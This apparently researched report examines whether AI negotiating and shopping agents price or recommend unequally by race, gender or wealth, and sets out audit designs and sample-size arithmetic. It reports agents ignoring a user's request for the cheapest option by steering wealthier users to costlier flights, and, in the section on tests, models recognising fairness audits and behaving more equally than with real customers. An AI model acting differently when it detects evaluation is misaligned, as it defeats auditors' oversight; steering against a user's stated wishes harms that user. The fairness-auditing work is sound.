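- **A relation that favours a higher price for one group.** Its limits could vary more, for example, as in the two-group example.
- **The reverse relation.** The most profitable price is lower for whichever group the model charged more before training.
- **An indirect relation.** One group visits fewer other dealers, and people who visit fewer dealers will pay more. Once the agent knows how many dealers someone has visited, their group adds nothing.

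Liu and colleagues have tested their seller in markets with correlated valuations, and a researcher could extend that test by linking buyers' valuations to their group.

The simulated buyers should follow a fixed rule that depends on their price limit, not their name. Otherwise the seller could learn to respond to stereotypes that the buyer model acts out. The reward should be in dollars, with a penalty for selling at a loss, and the training method shouldn't rescale the results for each buyer.

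Before and after training, the researchers would run a paired audit, in which two buyers with the same limit send the same messages under different names. If G is the average price for one group minus the average price for the other, the effect of training is

G(after) − G(before)

Researchers would calculate the gap between groups in opening offers and final prices, and compare how often the agent gave up on each group. They would also need to measure the gap for a harmless trait, such as birth month, to show how large a gap appears by chance. Using some names only in the final test would show whether the agent had learned about a group or only memorised particular names.

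| Simulated market | Possible result | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| No relation | The gap shrinks to about the size of the birth-month gap | Feedback from sales removes stereotypes that don't pay |
| No relation | The gap stays or grows | Training for profit preserves or amplifies what the model absorbed from text |
| A higher price for one group pays | A gap opens in that direction | The agent learned statistical discrimination from sales |
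| The reverse relation | The gap changes direction | Evidence from sales overrode the stereotype |
| Indirect relation | Buyers who report the same number of visits still get different prices | The agent uses the name as a shortcut despite having better information |

A gap might well survive in the first market, because small pricing mistakes cost a seller very little. Suppose the highest markup each buyer will accept is spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and the seller names one price. A markup of $1,000 is the most profitable. Half the buyers accept it, so the seller makes an average of $500 per buyer. If the seller instead charges one group a $900 markup and the other $1,100, it makes an average of $495 per buyer in each group. The $200 gap reduces its profit by 1%, and a training process with noisy results could easily fail to correct that.

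The same arithmetic suggests that an agent might not learn to price by group if group only weakly predicts limits. In Sagl's model of the Texas truck market, dealers who set prices using only demographics earned slightly less than dealers who charged uniform prices. Researchers would therefore need to vary how strongly group predicts limits and find the point at which the agent starts to use group.

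They would also need to repeat the training several times in each market. Ten thousand test negotiations can measure one trained agent precisely, but another training run from the same starting model could produce an agent that behaves differently. Repeating the training is practical, at least for a small model, since each of Miceli-Barone and colleagues' main training runs took at most a day on eight graphics processors.

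## Does hiding identity or sending an agent protect the buyer?

Buyers who expect a seller to judge them by race or gender could stay out of the showroom or send someone else to haggle. A buyer's AI agent lets them do both, since it can write to a dealer without identifying its user. There is a precedent from 1999, when some Americans had begun buying cars through a website.

### The internet car buyers

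Buyers using Autobytel.com, a referral service, entered their name, their address and the car they wanted. The site passed the request to a dealer, who replied with a price by phone or email, so buyers might not visit the dealership until they collected the car. Scott Morton and colleagues matched these requests to the sales in their data to see whether Autobytel's users paid different prices from other buyers.

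Offline, they had found a minority premium of 2.0% for Black buyers and 2.3% for Hispanic buyers. Adjusting for neighbourhood income, education, occupation and wealth cut it to 1.5% and 1.1%. Among buyers who traded in an old car, and so could easily drive to other dealers, it was 0.8% and 0.6%.

Most of the premium disappeared online. After the adjustments for neighbourhood, using Autobytel removed about 60% of the remaining premium for Black buyers and all of it for Hispanic buyers. Among customers of the same dealership, it offset nearly all of both premiums and half of the smaller premium that women paid.

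The dealers treated people equally even though they could usually have guessed a buyer's race, since they had each buyer's name and address and often spoke to them on the phone. They couldn't see the buyer's clothes, body language or current car. The buyers also had more information than usual, because the site showed them the dealer's invoice price. Autobytel encouraged dealers to quote fixed prices and to pay their internet salespeople by the number of cars sold instead of the profit on each, although many dealers ignored this. The researchers see the online results as further evidence that information and search costs mattered more than race itself.

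The Chicago audits suggest the opposite. The results may differ because Autobytel's dealers discriminated less than others, a possibility the researchers can't rule out.

The 3.1% of buyers in the data who used the site may also have been keener bargainers than the rest. To correct for this, the researchers used factors that predict use of the site but shouldn't affect the price, such as how many people in a city used the internet at work. The estimates still showed a saving for Hispanic buyers after this correction. For Black buyers, the corrected estimate was a discount of about 33%, which the researchers reject as unreasonably large. It was based on only 98 Autobytel users from heavily Black neighbourhoods. The evidence that the site helped Hispanic buyers is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it helped Black buyers.

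If Scott Morton and colleagues are right about the cause, an agent that knows the invoice price and contacts ten dealers should help its user more than an agent that only hides the user's name.

### What an agent gives away

An agent needs to know something about its user to shop well, and the way it shops may reveal what it knows. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested this with wireless headphones. They gave a buyer agent a short description of a consumer, such as a graduate student on a tight budget or a serious audiophile. Each consumer had a maximum price, from $50 to $500, that the agent never saw. The agent then talked to a seller agent with five pairs in stock, priced from $49.99 to $399.99. Afterwards, another model estimated the consumer's maximum price from the dialogue.

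Alavi and Nozari summarise these estimates with a slope, which measures how much the estimate changes when the buyer's true limit changes. With a slope of 1, a buyer who would pay $100 more gets an estimate that is $100 higher on average. With a slope of zero, the estimates don't depend on the buyer's limit.

| What the buyer agent received | What the estimating model read | Slope | Average estimate for the $50 buyer | Average estimate for the $500 buyer |
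|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description, no budget | The full dialogue | 1.00 | $88 | $510 |
| A description, no budget | The dialogue without identity cues | 0.93 | $91 | $486 |
| A description without words about money | The full dialogue | 0.85 | $142 | $520 |
| A secret dollar budget, no description | The full dialogue | 0.21 | $111 | $222 |

Removing the buyer's job, lifestyle, possessions and other identity cues from the dialogue made little difference, because the agent had already shopped as that buyer would. The student's agent debated whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about driver impedance and didn't object to the $399.99 price. The removal wasn't perfect, since one edited opening message still asked for something "reasonably priced". An agent given only a secret budget asked more generic questions and revealed much less about the buyer.

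A slope of 1.00 describes averages, not the accuracy of each estimate. Only 58% of individual estimates came within 25% of the target.

The researchers also made up the buyers and the most each would pay. They decided that the graduate student would pay $50, and the model largely agreed. It agreed less when the description was more ambiguous. For three buyers with a $300 limit, its average estimates were $290 for an investment analyst, $386 for a music enthusiast and $480 for an audio engineer. Claude Haiku 4.5 played every role, so the model that estimated the limit shared the buyer agent's associations about how students and audiophiles shop. The study is good evidence that an agent's behaviour reveals its user's description to the seller, but weaker evidence that a seller could work out what a real person would pay.

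### From one buyer's limit to a gap between groups

Alavi and Nozari's buyers differed in wealth and in how much they cared about sound, but the study didn't test race or gender. The seller never used the estimates to set a price. This kind of leak would produce unequal prices only if the seller's estimates differed between groups on average and the seller charged more when its estimate was higher.

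Suppose a seller adds k dollars to its price for every extra dollar it thinks a buyer would pay. Let D be the difference between two groups' average limits, and β the slope. Let e be the extra amount by which the seller overestimates one group compared with the other, even when their limits are the same. The average price gap is then roughly

k × (β × D + e)

A seller can charge one group more without knowing anyone's race or gender. For example, its estimate of a buyer's limit might rise 93 cents for each extra dollar the buyer is willing to pay, and its price might rise 50 cents for each dollar of that estimate. If one group is willing to pay $20 more for headphones, it would then pay $9.30 more on average. If both groups are willing to pay the same but the seller's estimates run $20 too high for one of them, that group would pay $10 more. In the first case, the dialogue may reveal so much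 about a buyer's limit that knowing the buyer's group wouldn't improve the estimate, but the average gap would remain.

Models without special training struggle to profit from information about a buyer, though they could still quote higher prices to buyers who seem richer. Cosentino and colleagues expect that training agents on whole negotiations, instead of single replies, would help them use this information. A company training an agent for profit might well train it this way.

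There is some evidence that gender can affect a deal even when the agents don't know it. Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra compared negotiations between people with negotiations between agents those people had instructed. The agents had no access to their users' characteristics, but *Agentic Interactions* reports that users' gender and personality still explained a substantial part of the outcomes, sometimes in the opposite direction from negotiations between people. Results also varied at least as much in the agents' negotiations as in the people's. Part of the reason may be what the researchers call "machine fluency", the skill of instructing an agent to pursue what its user wants. This skill varied with the kind of person giving the instructions, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025).

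Deleting a name from the conversation may not be enough to protect the buyer, because the user's instructions can act as a proxy for identity. Anthropic notes that this is somewhat in tension with Project Deal, where asking for aggressive tactics made little difference. But instructions can differ in many ways besides aggressiveness, and Project Deal's participants all worked at one AI company.

### When the buyer's own agent picks the dearer option

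An agent can also cost its user money without the seller doing anything. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to a user's personal data and asked them to recommend flights, health insurance or graduate programmes. In one case, the user wanted the cheapest flight to Chicago. An agent that knew nothing about the user suggested a $91 economy ticket. With access to the user's inbox, the agent found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class ticket, although the $91 ticket was still available.

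The full study has 325,000 trials with 13 models. The researchers invented 32 users, half of them rich and half struggling, and had them make identical requests. Each agent chose five options from a fixed list of 200. Every user saw the same list at the same prices, so any difference in cost came from the agent's choices.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every type of decision for which they gave enough valid answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest effect overall. The flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average, and the insurance plans cost $284 more per month. Averaged across models, flights recommended to wealthy users cost $85 more than those recommended by an agent with no personal data, and flights recommended to poorer users cost $51 less.

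This is different from charging two people different prices for the same car, because the more expensive flights were often direct or in a better cabin, and the more expensive insurance had lower deductibles (the amount a patient pays before the insurer does). Some wealthy users might have wanted these benefits. Poorer users might have been better off with more insurance than the agent suggested.

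The steering is harder to defend when the user asks for the cheapest option. In that case, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 ($21) and Opus 4.8 ($20). The models' responses rarely mentioned weighing anything against cost. A dollar limit reduced the gap more than the word "cheapest" did, bringing it close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

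Priyanshu and colleagues also tried blocking parts of the user's profile. The table shows how much more the recommendations for wealthy users cost, with insurance priced per month.

| Model and purchase | Nothing blocked | Finances blocked | Employment blocked | Neighbourhood blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, flights | $198 | $4 | $224 | $214 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, insurance | $284 | −$9 | $317 | $317 |
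| GPT-5.5, flights | $92 | −$1 | $123 | $99 |
| GPT-5.5, insurance | $122 | −$14 | $171 | $131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, flights | $177 | $17 | $197 | $178 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, insurance | $217 | −$3 | $246 | $236 |

Blocking financial data almost eliminated the gap, but blocking employment data widened it, by 40% for GPT-5.5's insurance recommendations. The researchers think the agents relied more heavily on the information that remained.

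Hiding financial data may not protect real buyers. The researchers combined the users' traits in every possible way, so a rich user was as likely to have an hourly job as an executive one. This helps to measure the effect of each trait separately, but it also meant that the agent couldn't infer a user's finances from their job or neighbourhood. With finances hidden, every rich user had a poor counterpart who looked identical to the agent, so the gap between rich and poor users had to fall to about zero. Real people's jobs and neighbourhoods tend to be related to their savings, so an agent that couldn't see a real user's bank balance could still guess it from their other traits.

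The inbox results are more informative about hidden data, because the agents had no profile and had to infer wealth from up to ten emails. Restricting how much an agent reads can make the steering worse. Opus 4.8's flight gap was $59 when it could open all ten emails and $248 when it could open only two. Agents may have opened the most revealing emails first. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, opened both financial emails first in 97% of the two-email trials. There was no significant gap when agents saw only the subject lines.

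An agent can also have the information without acting on it. GPT-5-nano looked up the user's finances in 87% of trials, but its flight recommendations for wealthy users cost only $13 more.

All the users were called Alex, so the study doesn't directly test race or gender. Black people and women are poorer on average, so if agents mainly respond to wealth, they would tend to steer white men towards more expensive options, which is the opposite of what the Chicago dealers did.

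### A budget can weaken an agent's haggling

Both studies suggest giving an agent a numerical spending limit. A secret budget leaked less than a description, and a price cap restricted the steering. But an agent with a generous budget may not try hard to save money.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and homes. The buyer agents' budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale price. Average discounts differed by up to nearly nine percentage points between budget levels, and buyers with bigger budgets generally got less off. Many agents accepted the first price they could afford, although their instructions were to get the lowest one. Part of the difference may arise because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can't buy without a discount.

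Some buyer agents also revealed their budget when the seller asked. The seller could then anchor on that figure, even if it was above the retail price, and several models sometimes paid more than retail as a result. Giving an agent a target well below the most its user would pay may be safer, though the agent could then miss a deal the user would have accepted.

### What a weaker agent costs

Two buyers with identical limits can also pay different prices because one has a better agent. Zhu and colleagues compared a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with three weaker ones, GPT-3.5 and two small versions of Qwen2.5. Relative to the price two strong agents agreed on, weaker buyer agents paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, and weaker seller agents received about 7% to 14% less.

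On a $21,000 car, 2% is $420, more than a fifth of the $2,000 surplus in the earlier example. The seller's loss is also larger than the "up to 14% of profit" described in Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025), because the figures in the paper are the prices buyers paid. A 14% lower price could wipe out a dealer's whole profit on a car.

The comparison covers 39 cases in which every pair of models reached a deal. The average payment was over $1.4 million, so expensive property must have dominated the average, and the percentages for cars could be quite different. One of the researchers, Jiaxin Pei, told Stanford HAI that he wouldn't trust an AI at all to negotiate his next car purchase.

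In these negotiations, the seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. If that holds more widely, paying for a better shopping agent may affect a buyer's price less than the dealer's choice of model does.

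Project Deal is a better test in one respect, because Anthropic assigned its stronger and weaker models at random to people trading real belongings. For the same item, sellers represented by Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than those represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference was 12% to 13% of the average price, which was about $20. Buyers gained almost as much from a better agent as sellers did, unlike in Zhu and colleagues' results. Zhu and colleagues gave both agents a retail price to refer to, but a coworker's old bicycle has no obvious price, so a weak buyer agent could more easily overpay in Project Deal.

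Later studies also find that stronger models do better against weaker ones. Ríos and colleagues found this in every scenario they tested, with Gemini 2.5 Pro among the winners and GPT-4.1 mini among the losers. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran over 5,000 games with more than 30 models. More capable agents created more value for the two sides to share, but they also took more from weaker opponents. Letting an agent reason for longer didn't reliably get it a better deal.

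However, general model rankings don't reliably predict which agent will get the best price. Liang and Xu found that changing which company's model did the selling shifted the split of the surplus by 7 to 18 percentage points, while switching between a strong and a weak model from the same company shifted it by about 17. Their weakest seller was Alibaba's best Qwen model, which was highly capable.

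Supporting software can also narrow the gap. *PieArena* (2026) added software that helps an agent plan its negotiation, and the weaker models improved far more than the frontier ones. A cheap agent with good software might therefore negotiate almost as well as an expensive one.

Users can also improve the outcome by taking part in the negotiation. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and found that agents earned 13.7% more on average when a user took part. Consulting the user only at the start raised earnings by 7.0%, while a user who only sent messages like "I'll leave it to you" added nothing. The gain was only 1.4% in the car sale and 12.4% in the bicycle sale. Another language model played the user, so real people might help less or more.

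### Who would have the weaker agent?

These experiments measure what a weaker agent costs, but they don't show who would have one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that ordinary consumers might rely on small models running on their own devices while large merchants use powerful ones in the cloud. This conjecture is plausible, but it compares consumers with companies rather than different groups of consumers with each other.

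*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) describes in more detail how people could end up with unequal agents. Companies may offer a basic agent cheaply and charge more for better reasoning, more tools or several agents working at once. People also differ in their ability to set goals for an agent and supervise it. Those with few alternatives may depend on their agent more, and so lose more when it performs badly. The paper argues that these inequalities could arise but doesn't measure them, and it doesn't try to trace how they would interact with race, gender or class.

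The Autobytel study may be the closest thing to evidence about race. In neighbourhoods where more than three quarters of residents were Black or Hispanic, only 1% of buyers used the service, compared with 3.1% of all buyers, even though buyers there stood to save the most. Women used it almost as often (2.8%) as buyers overall.

The figures are from 1999, when far fewer people had internet access, and chatbots may spread more evenly. Sharp and colleagues point out that ChatGPT use has grown quickly in low- and middle-income countries, partly because people can use it in ordinary language. Even if everyone had an agent, some people's agents could be better than others'.

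People with a poor agent may not realise that they need a better one. In Project Deal, 28 participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which was which, 17 preferred the results Opus got them and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance.

*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequality people already face. For car buyers, the available numbers allow a rough comparison. Weaker buyer agents paid up to about 2% more in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. In Chicago, dealers' final offers were higher for Black buyers than for white men, by 3.7% of the car's cost for Black women and 9.4% for Black men. A Black buyer might therefore do better with a mediocre agent than in person, provided the agent otherwise bargains about as well as they would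 and the dealer's agent doesn't respond to race through some proxy.

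## How can a negotiating agent be audited for unequal treatment?

An auditor can send a seller agent the same messages twice and change only the buyer's name, whereas Ayres and Siegelman had to compare different people, however carefully they matched their testers. Language models usually carry nothing over from one conversation to the next, so the auditor can repeat the test as often as the budget allows. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an audit of this kind in academic peer review. Researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the same manuscript under different combinations of author name, university and field, ran each combination 50 times per prompt, and collected 402,500 responses.

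### Building the test

An audit of a car dealer's agent could work like this:

1. Every buyer asks about the same car. The agent's instructions always give the same cost, list price and lowest acceptable price.
2. A fixed script plays the buyer. It asks for a price, raises its own offer in set steps, and has stock answers ready for likely questions about jobs, addresses and financing.
3. The auditor changes one cue to the buyer's group, such as the name at the end of the first message.
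4. The auditor runs each version many times, in random order.

The fixed-step concession rule from Chicago suits this purpose better than the split-the-difference rule. Suppose the agent opens at $21,000 with one buyer and $21,500 with another. If both buyers started at $20,000 and split the difference, their next offers would be $20,500 and $20,750. The second buyer would then seem more eager to buy, so the script could cause part of any later gap in the agent's prices. If both buyers instead raise their offers by $200 a turn whatever the agent does, their offers stay identical.

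Testing the names in random order matters because the company might change its prices or the model during the test. If all the Black-sounding names came on the second day, such a change would look like discrimination. Some agents remember earlier customers, in which case each conversation needs a fresh copy of the agent.

The final price is only one of the things to record.

| What to record | What it could reveal |
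|---|---|
| First offer | A higher price before any haggling |
| Last offer | A worse price for the same persistence |
| Concession at each turn | Slower discounts after equal opening offers |
| Refusals | An agent that gives up on some buyers sooner |
| Questions | More probing for some buyers' limits |
| Extra hurdles | Demands for a deposit or proof of income before naming a price |

Differences in tone are harder to list in advance. *Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of language models answering library users, trained classifiers to guess a user's group from the model's reply alone. If a classifier does better than chance, the replies differ by group, and further analysis can find the words responsible. An auditor of a seller agent would first have to delete the buyer's name from the replies, because the classifier could otherwise guess the group from the name. The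 differences a classifier finds may also be harmless.

### Scripted buyers and realistic ones

When buyers follow a script, any price gap larger than chance would produce must come from the seller's side. But as in Chicago, a scripted audit leaves out differences in how groups bargain. To include those differences, the auditor needs buyers, either people or language models, who haggle without a script.

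Language models are risky stand-ins for human buyers because they may act out stereotypes of the people they play. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that when researchers assign a simulated user one attribute, other, unmentioned traits can shift too. One solution is to withhold the buyer's identity from the model and have a separate program add the name to its messages.

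A simulated buyer can also follow rules hidden from the agent being tested. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 agents against a counterpart whose private limit and bargaining rules the researchers knew but the agents did not. They argue that it is hard to tell why a negotiation went badly when two language models simply haggle with each other.

Tests with scripted buyers and tests with real buyers can give different results, so an auditor learns more by running both. If scripted buyers get equal prices but real women pay $300 more than real men, the agent is probably responding to how people bargain. If scripted buyers get unequal prices but real buyers get equal ones, some real buyers may be making up for worse treatment by bargaining harder.

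### How many negotiations are enough?

Offers vary from one conversation to the next even when the buyer's identity doesn't matter. The number of negotiations needed per group is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much offers vary within a group, and δ is the gap the auditor wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of size δ.

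If negotiated prices have a standard deviation of $900, detecting a $1,000 gap takes about 13 negotiations per group. Detecting a $100 gap takes about 1,270 per group, a hundred times as many.

In Chicago, white women made 53 visits and white men made 153. With the same $900 standard deviation, an audit of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about $400 or more. A real gap of $92, the difference between white women's and white men's final offers, would have reached statistical significance only about one time in ten, though comparing testers at the same dealership may have improved these odds somewhat. The Chicago audit was therefore too small to reliably show whether dealers charged white women slightly more.

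Pairing can reduce the number of negotiations an audit needs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) compared responses to the same medical case with the same seed, the number that starts a model's random draws. If the two offers in each pair have a correlation of 0.5, an auditor needs about 635 pairs to detect a $100 gap, half as many negotiations as without pairing.

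More conversations can't make up for too few names, though. Suppose the average quote varies from name to name within a group, with a standard deviation of $100, for reasons unrelated to race or gender. With five names per group, the audit can't reliably detect a gap smaller than about $177, even with a million conversations. With 20 names per group, that limit falls to about $89. The Chicago study had the same problem because it used only five Black male testers.

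### Separating a gap from noise

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a medical agent chooses a different action when given the same case again. The researchers ran 16 invented cases ten times each, and the agent's action differed in 8.7% of comparisons between two runs. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero eliminated the differences in three of four models run on the researchers' own computer. A model accessed through an outside company's service still varied between runs.

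Counting how often a new name changes a decision is misleading, because decisions also vary between conversations under the same name. Suppose a seller agent walks away from 10% of buyers with one name and 20% of buyers with another. Two conversations under different names will end differently 26% of the time, but two under the same name will also end differently 25% of the time, averaged over the two names. The doubled refusal rate adds only one percentage point. Comparing 10% with 20% directly works much better, and about 196 conversations per group would be enough to detect that difference.

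### What AgentFairBench found

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) is a ready-made audit for agents that make decisions about people. It uses 48 short profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and emergency patients, written with no name, pronoun, age or location. It then presents each profile under six names, one for each combination of race or ethnicity (white, Black or Hispanic) and gender (male or female).

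In hiring, the model decided whether to interview the candidate and scored them out of 100. In lending, it approved or rejected the loan and chose one of five interest-rate tiers. In triage, it decided whether the patient needed urgent attention and rated the urgency from 1 to 5.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Some prompts told the model to decide immediately, and others told it to reason first, simulate a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or say whether it wanted more information. A control prompt was as long as the reasoning prompt but didn't ask for reasoning. They collected 7,909 decisions in total from three Anthropic models and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B.

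An earlier draft reported substantial disparities because of a statistical mistake. For each profile, the researchers divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the typical difference between two identical runs. The result, about 2.4, looked like bias, but the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are, so the ratio would usually exceed 1 even without bias.

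The same thing would happen with prices. Suppose an agent's quotes for one car follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100, whatever the buyer's name. Two quotes will differ by $113 on average. Among six quotes, the highest will exceed the lowest by $253 on average, about 2.25 times as much, even though the names have no effect. This artefact accounts for nearly all of the draft's ratio of 2.4.

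The correction compares the spread among six groups with the spread expected from six draws of ordinary noise. It reduced the number of comparisons that exceeded the noise from 32 of 40 to ten. Most of those ten were cases where Llama's outputs varied so little from run to run that there was almost no noise to compare with.

Morla and colleagues also tested for a consistent order among the groups. They shuffled the six names' scores within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the groups' averages were as far apart as the real ones. Of 34 combinations of model, domain and instructions, four showed a difference that remained statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and names associated with white men scored lowest in each. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

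The effect on interviews was larger in one of the four, a Claude Sonnet model making immediate decisions, which advanced 50% of candidates with white male names and 65% of those with Black female names. But in another test, Black men scored lowest, by a wider margin, in a result that just missed statistical significance. The researchers used only five names per group, so they can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of its particular names.

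The interest-rate tier is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a price, and it showed no significant differences. The lending test had a 92% chance of detecting a shift of 0.8 standard deviations, but only a 48% chance of detecting one of 0.5. If the standard deviation were $900, as in the car example, the test would miss a $450 gap about half the time.

The benchmark also measured how often a model asked for more information, since such requests are an extra hurdle. In hiring, Claude Haiku asked for more information on 17% of candidates with Black female names and 10% of those with white male names, but a difference this large could easily be due to chance. An earlier version reported a near-significant result because a coding error had discarded two thirds of Haiku's data.

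To check that the benchmark could detect bias, the researchers built a fake model that took 25 points off every Black woman's score, and the benchmark detected it. An auditor of a seller agent could test the audit method the same way, by secretly adding $200 to some buyers' quotes. A small planted gap is a more useful test than a large one, which almost any method would detect.

A follow-up, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), found even less difference between groups. It tested 36 of the profiles on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using 40,726 requests. None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests. Black names got ratings about 0.05 points higher than white names on a five-point scale, which loosely agrees with the direction of the earlier result.

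### Names carry more than race

Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers what the benchmark's names suggested to them. All ten recognised the intended race every time. They also rated Black-sounding names as lower in social status 56% of the time and white-sounding names 0% of the time, and 95% of the time they assumed that people with Hispanic names were born abroad. A seller agent that quotes a different price to a buyer named Lakisha may be responding to any of these associations. Salinas and colleagues make the same point about their own audit, which measures the effect of names and doesn't isolate race.

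An auditor can narrow this down by giving every buyer the same stated job and income, and by trying other cues such as dialect, a photograph or an outright statement of race or gender. Born and colleagues found a salary gap in the same direction whether they stated gender or signalled it through names, so a quirk of the names is a less likely explanation. However, Young and Matthews cite a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped.

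Inserting an irrelevant word into the prompt as a placebo helps auditors check whether any extra word would have changed the price. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted "Black", "White" or the placebo "standing" at the same point in a prompt. On average across five models, "standing" lowered the task score by only 0.008, while "White" raised it by 0.025 and "Black" raised it by 0.102.

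Even an irrelevant trait like birth month can have associations, so an invented one, such as membership of a nonexistent club, makes a better placebo.

### When the model can tell it is a test

A model that recognises a fairness test may behave better than it would with customers. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. The gap was $121 when the requests also described different situations, which disguised the test.

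Vohra and Ravikiran asked models directly what they thought a request was for. When shown identical applications under different names, the models said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time and always ranked the applicants equally. They did exactly the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so equal ranks may just be the sensible answer when applications are otherwise identical. When the tests were disguised, only 2% of the models' open-ended answers mentioned fairness or bias.

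A haggling agent normally sees one buyer at a time, so it can't detect an audit by comparing buyers. A buyer who raises the offer by $200 in every reply could still look artificial, so the auditor can vary the car, the wording and the opening offer from one pair of buyers to the next, as long as both buyers in a pair use the same ones.

An audit should also use the dealer's actual system prompt, listings and tools, because testing the same model with a bare prompt could miss unequal treatment. Morla and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks, who found that instructions against bias removed hiring disparities in bare prompts but stopped working once the prompts included realistic detail.

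Audit results may not apply to another version of the agent, either. Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on pain treatment and made 1,386 comparisons. They found no racial or sex difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the configurations varied widely in how often they gave the same white male patient the higher opioid dose, from 6% to 93% of responses. Hosted models can also change without notice. Bellibatlu and colleagues made 400 calls to one service and received 48 different identifiers for the system behind it.

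An auditor should record the date, the exact model version if the company reveals it, and the full instructions, then repeat the audit after every update. A small test between audits could catch sudden large changes, since 13 negotiations per group are enough to detect a $1,000 gap.

### Stereotype or profit?

A price gap doesn't show whether the agent is repeating an association from its training text or trying to charge people as much as they will pay. An auditor with access to the agent can investigate this by changing the evidence it receives, without retraining it. *PrefBench* offers a suitable simulator.

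Suppose the agent's instructions include past sales. In one version, women accepted higher prices than men, and in the other, men accepted higher prices than women. The simulated buyers' limits match the records each time. Let G₁ be the amount by which the agent charges women more than men in the first version, and G₂ the same amount in the second. Then

- (G₁ − G₂)/2 is the part of the gap that follows the evidence
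- (G₁ + G₂)/2 is the part that stays the same

If the agent charges women $300 more in the first version and $100 less in the second, then $200 of the effect follows the evidence, which looks like statistical discrimination. The remaining $100 is a markup on women in both versions. It looks more like a stereotype, but the agent could be combining the sales records with its own earlier guess about what women will pay.

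The auditor could help separate these by changing the agent's goal, telling it that the dealer earns the same fee on every sale, whatever the price. The agent would then have no reason to charge more based on a guess about the buyer's limit. If the $100 gap remains, the agent is probably not charging it for profit, although it may still be haggling by default. Priyanshu and colleagues similarly changed the goal by asking shopping agents for the cheapest option.

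Models without special training are poor at using information about buyers, so an agent might ignore the sales records. The auditor should therefore also include records that link price to another fact about the buyer, such as whether they have a car to trade in. If the agent ignores that too, the auditor can't tell from the test how it would use race or gender.

### What outsiders can test

Customers, journalists and regulators can send a negotiating agent matched buyers, even though they usually can't change its instructions or see its lowest acceptable price. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) points out that enforcement against racial steering in US housing has long relied on paired testers.

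Outsiders have less control over the test conditions than the company does. The dealer might sell the car between two tests, or the agent might recognise a returning account. Outsiders can reduce these problems by having both buyers negotiate within minutes of each other, using new accounts in the same area, and by alternating which buyer goes first.

Auditors can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes auditors who each question a model separately and exchange only summary statistics. Ten consumer organizations could each run 127 negotiations per buyer group, which together would provide the 1,270 per group needed to detect a $100 price gap. Each organization would have to test both buyer groups, because otherwise a price difference between two cities could be mistaken for one between two races.

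Paired tests can't reveal a gap that comes from differences in buyers' behaviour. Only records of real sales would show that, and the company usually has them. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* recommends that companies monitor prices across protected groups even when the agent is never given anyone's identity. That would require the company to know or estimate its customers' race and gender, and it may have deliberately avoided collecting that data.

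### Putting a price on a name

Refusals and hurdles are hard to compare with a $200 price gap, but *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) introduces a method that could express them in dollars. The researchers had shopping agents choose between two matched products, one with an extra selling point in its description. They raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. That price increase is the selling point's price-equivalent.

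Researchers tested seven models in 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. At equal prices, GPT-4o almost always chose the headphones with added text, whether that text was a best-seller claim or a bland sentence. The best-seller claim was worth about 13% of the price, or $17 on a $130 pair, and the bland sentence only about 2%, a difference that the equal-price choices didn't show.

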